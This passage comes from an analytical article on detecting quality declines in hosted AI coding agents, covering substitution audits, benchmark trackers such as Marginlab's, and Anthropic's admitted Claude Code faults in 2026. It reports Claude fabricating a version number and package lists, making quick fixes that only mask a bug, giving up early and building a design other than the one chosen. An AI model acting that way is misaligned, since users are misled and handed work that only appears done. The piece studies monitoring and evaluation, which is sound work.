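Some services reveal the probability of each token, which makes auditing far cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues requested one token at a time and compared its average probabilities on different dates. When given an altered model and an unaltered one, their method ranked the altered model as more changed about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, instead of $146. Chauvin's team monitored 189 services for more than four months and found, for example, nine likely changes in 14 models hosted by the company Fireworks. The method cannot show whether a change came from the weights, the software or the hardware.

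These methods are hard to use on Claude. Anthropic does not publish its weights, which rules out *API-TAIL*, and in March 2025 Cai and colleagues found that the company did not provide token probabilities either. An auditor also lacks a trusted copy of the model to compare with. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested companies that resell access to well-known models and found that one reseller's GPT-5 gave measurably different answers from OpenAI's own. That comparison used OpenAI's official service as the standard, which isn't possible when the official service is the one under suspicion.

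Users can compare Claude's current answers with its earlier ones. Someone could have saved 250 short answers from Opus 4.5 in November, using the API at fixed settings, and run the same prompts again in January. A difference would have shown that something had changed, but not that Claude had become worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much two services' answers differed and how much their accuracy differed on programming problems.

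A subscription makes the comparison harder still. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically cannot control a hosted service's prompts or sampling, or see its internal logs. An ordinary update to Claude Code could also change the answers, and reduced thinking could be mistaken for a different model. In an experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, an audit flagged a complete change of model 78% of the time, but it also flagged a change of reasoning effort in the same model 61% of the time. The audit distinguished the two cases better when it estimated the share of answers that came from another model, which it put at 53% for the real substitution and 14% for the change of effort.

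Anthropic could settle the question with a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. Customers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of Anthropic. But only Anthropic can set up such a system.

### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

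OpenAI's investigation of Codex in October 2025 shows how much more a company can learn than outsiders can. Complaints had grown after gpt-5-codex launched on 15 September, although OpenAI saw no decline in its own use or main statistics. Tibo reports that the company moved all its employees to the same set-up as its customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. A new feedback tool let engineers trace a complaint to the machine that had handled the request, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

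The team also checked whether users' continued use of Codex from hour to hour varied with the model, the version of the program, the time of day, the hardware or the type of subscription. This analysis and evaluations of each kind of hardware helped identify the older machines that OpenAI then removed. Engineers also compared the exact tokens that reached the model over several months and found two extra line breaks around the description of the tools, which turned out not to matter.

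OpenAI blamed several small faults and changes in how people used Codex. It found no single large cause and reported no deliberate downgrade. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, as they do with Anthropic's account.

OpenAI's investigation of Codex was thorough but apparently missed a fault in the harness. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, traced a problem to a security measure that ran before the main program started and first shipped on 1 October in version 0.43.0. OpenAI's report at the end of that month did not mention it, even though the team had evaluated every version from 0.40 onwards. johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day. Codex was therefore also changing just as Marginlab's plotted results for Claude Code began.

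### Deliberate downgrading and the January data

The January results show that Anthropic did not replace Opus 4.5 throughout the month with a model that passed 38% of the tasks, as in the earlier example. Marginlab would then have measured a fall of about 20 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the actual fall runs from 0.3 to 7.9 points. If the 58% baseline was exact, that range is consistent with Anthropic sending about 2% to 40% of runs to the weaker model, but if the baseline was a rough estimate, the true share could easily be zero.

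Mild compression is a more plausible way to save money, but it does not explain the drop well. In Cai and colleagues' tests, rounding to 8 bits usually lowered large models' scores by less than a point. Anthropic could have compressed Opus 4.5 that much without Marginlab noticing. A 4-point fall would suggest heavier compression, unless small errors add up over a long coding task. The tests used short questions, so they do not rule that out.

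Reduced thinking would have been the easiest version to check, but Marginlab's tracker did not yet display tokens or running time in January.

Past cases suggest an accident. Anthropic and OpenAI have both documented faults that made their products worse, while nobody has produced comparable evidence that Anthropic secretly replaced or compressed a model. But this record is biased, because a company is much more likely to announce a bug it has fixed than a saving it has hidden. Marginlab's result doesn't favour either explanation, since a 4-point drop would look the same on its graph whether it was deliberate or accidental.

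## Can the score stay level while the product gets worse?

Yes, and this probably happened in spring 2026. In March and April, Anthropic made three changes that it later admitted had harmed Claude Code, but Marginlab's tracker showed no significant fall while two of them were in force. One of those two could not have affected Marginlab's runs, and the other may have reduced the number of passes too little for the fall to be significant.

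On 6 April, StanAngeloff started a Hacker News discussion titled *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. StanAngeloff had been writing more and more rules to stop Claude from jumping to the easiest fix, and had caught it trying to edit files before reading them. But they also noted that Marginlab's tracker, which by then followed Opus 4.6, showed a status of "Nominal". The comment gave no pass rates, so "Nominal" presumably means only that no window showed a significant fall.

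This episode tests the tracker better than January's did, because Anthropic later explained what had gone wrong and when.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Work affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions that used the default |
| Caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour |
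| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Sessions with the new system prompt |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Marginlab missed the problems, and Anthropic also had trouble finding them. It began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its staff's own use of Claude Code nor its internal tests reproduced the problems.

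### The cut in reasoning effort

The effort cut should have been the easiest of the three for Marginlab to detect, because it lasted a month and applied to ordinary sessions. But the tracker could detect it only if Marginlab's runs used the default setting and the lower effort reduced scores enough on Marginlab's tasks.

Marginlab's runs probably used medium effort. According to LLMx Tech, a site about AI tools, Claude Code switched Max and Team subscribers to medium in version 2.1.68. Marginlab always tested the latest release, and in January it was paying $200 a month, the price of the largest Max plan. One commenter, fxtentacle, wondered whether the tracker used the API instead and so escaped whatever was happening to subscribers. That would have made little difference to the default, because API customers had been on medium too. VentureBeat (2026), a technology news site, cites a Claude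 Code release note from 7 April that raised their default to high.

Marginlab could have avoided the cut only by choosing a higher effort setting itself. Its Codex tracker included the effort setting in the model's name, "gpt-5.2-high", while its Claude tracker named only the model. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Marginlab didn't change Claude Code's setting.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. Anthropic's own tests found "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks, but it published no figures. The tracker can supply a rough upper limit. By 6 April, the effort cut was 33 days old, so every run in the thirty-day window had taken place after it. If the window held 1,400 runs, as it did in the account of the Opus 4.6 tracker, a fall of 2.3 points would have triggered an alert. With an exact baseline of 55.8%, the chance of an alert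 would have been:

| True fall (points) | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 98% |

The effort cut therefore probably lowered the score on these tasks by less than about 4.5 points. That limit rises to about 6 points if the baseline came from 700 runs, or two weeks of testing. A loss of 2 or 3 points would fit the "Nominal" reading well.

This assumes that Marginlab measured its baseline in February, when the default was still high. A baseline from after 4 March would already include any harm from the cut.

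Performance could also drop slightly on Marginlab's tasks but more on other work. SWE-Bench Pro's detailed task descriptions leave the agent less to work out for itself. LLMx Tech considered medium effort fine for simple edits but damaging on complex work. In StanAngeloff's discussion, phillipcarter reported almost none of the problems others described, and thought a habit of splitting work into narrow, specific tasks might be the reason. Marginlab's tasks are more like these than like a vague request to redesign a large program.

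Token counts would have been more revealing than pass rates because they should have dropped on the day of the change even if Claude Code still passed the same tasks. Marginlab's tracker displayed them by then, but StanAngeloff quoted only the status.

A rise in the score after 7 April would also have been informative, but Marginlab had little time to find one. Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6 nine days later, and Marginlab could have completed only about 450 runs by then. Comparing those with the previous 1,400 would have given a standard error of 2.7 points, nearly as large as a 3-point recovery. Marginlab's default may also not have changed that day. The release note that VentureBeat cites lists API, Team and Enterprise customers among those returned to high effort, but not Pro or Max subscribers. Anthropic's later account dates the reversal to 7 April without making that distinction.

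### The caching bug

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the record of a session, so the model still has the reasons for its earlier edits when it takes the next step. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of that record, called a *prompt cache*, so they don't have to process the whole conversation again for each request. If the user stops working for long enough, the servers delete the copy, which makes the next request slow and expensive.

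On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make that next request cheaper. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to remove the old reasoning from the record once. Because of a bug, it did this on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

Suppose a programmer goes to lunch halfway through a long bug fix. Afterwards, Claude can still see its morning edits but not its reasons for them, and with each new turn it also loses its reasons for the afternoon's edits. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, Claude loses its reasoning for the current step too. Users described the result as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

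The bug could have lowered Marginlab's score only if a run sat idle for an hour. Marginlab's agent worked through each task without waiting for anyone to reply, so its runs had no such pauses. Even a thousand runs a day would not have revealed the bug, because none of them would have been affected.

Anthropic had trouble reproducing the bug. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so tests of the public version missed it. The faulty code had also passed several human and automated reviews, and tests of individual parts and of the whole program. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug in version 2.1.101.

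A tracker could catch this kind of fault by stopping a task halfway, waiting more than an hour and then asking the agent to continue. The wait would add little to the cost. But the tester would have to suspect that pauses could cause trouble before knowing that they did.

### The instruction to write less

Anthropic added the word limits because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. It removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and found that the limits caused the 3% drop on one evaluation. The drop was the same for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

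Marginlab was unlikely to detect a loss that small in four days, when 50 runs a day would have given it only about 200 runs. If Opus 4.7 normally passed 65% of the tasks, the standard error would be 3.4 points, and a fall would have to reach about 6 points to be statistically significant. If Anthropic's 3% is taken to mean 3 points, the tracker would have had about a one in five chance of raising an alert. It would need roughly 1,560 runs, or a month of testing, for an 80% chance.

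Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that Marginlab already had a baseline for Opus 4.7. The word limits arrived on the same day as the model, so Marginlab could not have tested the model without them until 20 April. If it used the first two weeks as its baseline, the limits would have affected four of those 14 days and made the baseline about 0.9 points too low. A later 3-point fall would then have looked like about 2 points.

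### Laurenzo's audit

Stella Laurenzo of AMD instead examined the records of real work and posted the results on 2 April on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026), the post drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days.

The audit covered 6,852 session files, which contained 234,760 uses of tools and 17,871 blocks of thinking. Three of its measures attracted the most attention:

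- *Depth of thinking.* The audit estimated that this had fallen by about 67% by late February.
- *Reading before editing.* Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.
- *Stopping badly.* Laurenzo used a *stop hook*, a small program that runs when the agent tries to finish. It looked for signs that Claude was giving up early, avoiding responsibility for a problem or asking for unnecessary permission. It found none before 8 March and an average of ten a day from then until the end of the month.

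Claude also began to rewrite whole files more often instead of making small edits. None of this necessarily makes a benchmark run fail. An agent that edits too soon may break something, see the error and fix it. The run can then still pass, even though the agent looks clearly worse to a person watching.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied as bcherny and disputed the measure of thinking. In February, Anthropic had begun hiding Claude's thinking from the screen, which also kept it out of the transcripts stored on users' computers. Cherny wrote that this did not affect the thinking itself. Someone who analysed those transcripts, or had Claude do so, might wrongly conclude that the thinking had stopped.

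Cherny acknowledged two changes that did affect it. From 9 February, Opus 4.6 used *adaptive thinking*, in which the model adjusts how long it thinks instead of using a fixed budget. The second change was the cut to medium effort in early March, which Cherny called the best balance of quality, speed and cost for most users. Claude Code had announced the cut in a dialog box, but richardjennings had not noticed it and estimated losing about a day of work as a result.

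The dates help separate these explanations. Adaptive thinking could have caused the fall in thinking that had already happened by late February, but the effort cut came too late. The bad stops fit the effort cut better, since they began four days after it. Cherny's objection doesn't affect the counts of bad stops or of reads before edits, because neither depends on whether the transcripts included Claude's thinking. However, the jump from zero to ten bad stops a day would be much weaker evidence if Laurenzo had only just started using the stop hook.

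Cherny later found direct evidence of a problem with adaptive thinking. After reading five transcripts a user had submitted, he confirmed that every request had used high effort. But Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while the company investigated.

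Anthropic's April account does not list adaptive thinking among its three causes. Marginlab's tracker was also poorly suited to detecting any harm from adaptive thinking, which became the default only four days after Opus 4.6 came out. Most or all of the runs behind the Opus 4.6 baseline would have included it, so the baseline would already have reflected any harm.

The audit also has weaknesses. Laurenzo called the work very consistent, but nobody repeated the same tasks each month, and a growing project can make an unchanged agent look worse. The audit covers only one working environment, with unusually demanding tasks. According to the report, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it by analysing its own session logs. rileymichael found this ironic because the report's complaint was that Claude could no longer think. The counts could still be right, but someone should check them against the original files.

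A commenter called noxa, who claimed to have written the report, rejected Cherny's explanation. The commenter alleged that Anthropic varied the amount of thinking with demand and had given subscribers about a tenth of the normal depth almost all day, every day, for a month, even at maximum effort. Thariq Shihipar denied on 11 April that Anthropic degraded its models to cope with demand. If Marginlab was still testing on a subscription, the "Nominal" reading counts somewhat against noxa's claim, because such a severe cut would probably have lowered the pass rate by more than a few points. The reading doesn't rule out a milder cut, or one that didn't affect Marginlab's account.

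Some complaints fit neither noxa's account nor Anthropic's. summarity had noticed the same decline in Opus 4.6 through Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which does not run on a Claude subscription. Anthropic's three changes applied only to Claude Code and two related products, so they should not have affected Copilot. Adaptive thinking might have affected it, if Copilot used adaptive thinking. Otherwise, summarity may have been seeing random variation, or noticing faults more after reading about them.

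### The BridgeBench claim

While Laurenzo's audit was spreading, much weaker evidence became just as popular. BridgeMind runs BridgeBench, a test of how often models make things up. On 12 April it announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, moving the model from second place to tenth. It called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model.

The two results came from different tests. As VentureBeat reports, the AI researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier test covered six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks they shared, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of that drop came from one task on which Claude had fabricated something, and BridgeMind had not repeated the task to see whether Claude would do so again.

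The earlier test had only those six tasks, so it is odd that its score is 83.3% in one comparison and 87.6% in the other. Calcraft may have used a different scoring measure from the one in BridgeMind's announcement. Either way, the 15-point fall is very weak evidence that Opus 4.6 had changed, because the 24 new tasks could have been harder.

Marginlab's design avoids BridgeBench's mistake, provided that Marginlab keeps its tasks the same. Laurenzo's audit has a milder version of this problem, because the work changed from month to month. But the audit deserves much more weight than BridgeBench, because it drew on thousands of sessions and measured behaviour that BridgeBench ignored. Anthropic also later confirmed that something had gone wrong with Claude Code in the weeks the audit covered, though it did not confirm the audit's figures.

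### What passing the tests leaves out

A patch can pass every hidden test and still be bad code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that project maintainers would not have accepted many patches that the automatic grader passed. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-generated patches. They decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason for any request: the patch did not work, it broke other code, or the code was poor.

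This matters for a tracker if quality can fall without affecting the tests. For example, virtualritz asked Claude to fix a function that rotated images incorrectly. Claude found the function but, instead of fixing it, added a correction everywhere the program used it. If every correction is right, the tests will pass, but the next programmer to use the function will get the wrong rotation. A tracker that records only passes would give this patch the same score as a proper repair.

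Newer benchmarks try to grade what maintainers care about. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each and defined what they would accept. The grading combines tests with written criteria. Cognition, which makes coding agents, reports that the benchmark's false positive rate, which measures how often it accepts bad patches, is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. A daily tracker based on such a test could detect a decline in quality that Marginlab's would miss, although written criteria may be harder to apply consistently from day to day.

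Much of a user's frustration also comes from having to correct the agent. StanAngeloff used to get a usable design plan on the first attempt and now needed several rounds. loloquwowndueo chose one of two designs that Claude had proposed, left it to work and found that it had built the other. Marginlab's runs have no user who states a preference halfway through or explains a mistake, so an agent could become much worse at taking correction without failing more of Marginlab's tasks.

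The score may also fail to reflect problems in long sessions. In a project that lasts all day, the agent has to remember decisions from hours earlier, keep a plan up to date and follow rules that the user set at the start. 8note had given Claude a collection of well-tested scripts, but Claude kept writing new ones, which brought back old bugs and added others. A SWE-Bench Pro task starts from a clean copy of the code and ends with a single patch, so it offers few opportunities for this kind of failure.

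A pass rate also doesn't show how much of a subscription each task uses up. The caching bug changed the record on every turn, so the processed copy no longer matched and the servers had to redo more of the work. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits earlier than expected. On the day the bug began, Anthropic also announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowance faster during busy periods on weekdays. Shihipar estimated that about 7% of users would reach a limit they would not have reached before. For those users, Claude Code had become less useful even if every patch was as good as before.

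Marginlab's extra measurements could reveal some of these problems. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* says that if tool calls rise while the pass rate falls, the agent may be working without making progress. If running time rises without a matching rise in tokens, the cause may be slow servers or the agent's loop. Such changes could appear before the pass rate moves. But the significance thresholds in that account apply to the pass rate, so readers would have to judge for themselves whether a change in tokens or tool calls was larger than usual.

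### What Anthropic promised

By the time Anthropic explained the three faults, on 23 April, some customers had cancelled their subscriptions. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits and promised several changes to how it develops Claude Code:

- More of its staff will use exactly the same version as customers.
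- Each change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of tests on every model, including tests of what individual lines do.
- A change that might make Claude less capable will have a longer trial period and reach users gradually.
- Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Anthropic will improve the tool that it uses to review code.

The broader tests should help most with faults like the word limits, which weeks of testing on a narrower set had missed. They would help less with the caching bug, because even a large set of short tasks has no session that sits idle for an hour. Better code review might have caught that bug. When Anthropic gave its review tool the faulty change along with the other code needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

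Releasing changes gradually would let Anthropic compare users who have a change with users who don't. It could also make Marginlab's results harder to interpret, because a tracker with one account would be in only one group. Its score could fall while most customers were unaffected, or stay level while many had problems.

### The tracker after April

The tracker always moved to the newest model, as qwesr123 had explained, so it needed a new baseline after each release. Until Marginlab had one, it couldn't tell whether a low score was a decline or the model's normal level. Opus 4.6 was the newest model for 70 days. If Marginlab spent 20 of those collecting 1,000 runs for a baseline, it could look for declines on only the remaining 50.

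These gaps come at a bad time, because Anthropic adjusts Claude Code for each new model. It began preparing for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the release, and the word limits were part of that work. A better model can also hide a worse harness. If a new model raises the pass rate by 11 points and a fault in the harness lowers it by 3, the graph will show only a rise of 8.

The last Marginlab reading for Claude Code that anyone quoted publicly seems to be the "Nominal" of 6 April. Brown measured pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro over 95 days, and the results may indicate what came next, though Brown did not attribute them to Marginlab. Brown put the normal rate at about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. After about a month at the higher level, the rate fell to about 52%. Brown called the drop statistically significant and suggested that quantization, routing or load might have caused it.

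Brown's figures warrant caution because a seller of access to many models benefits if customers worry that one is declining. Brown also said the drop lasted about a week but gave the pass rate for only one day. If that day had 50 runs, 52% would mean 26 passes, just low enough to be statistically significant against a baseline of 65%. Chance alone would produce a result that low on about 4% of days, or roughly four times in 95 days of testing.
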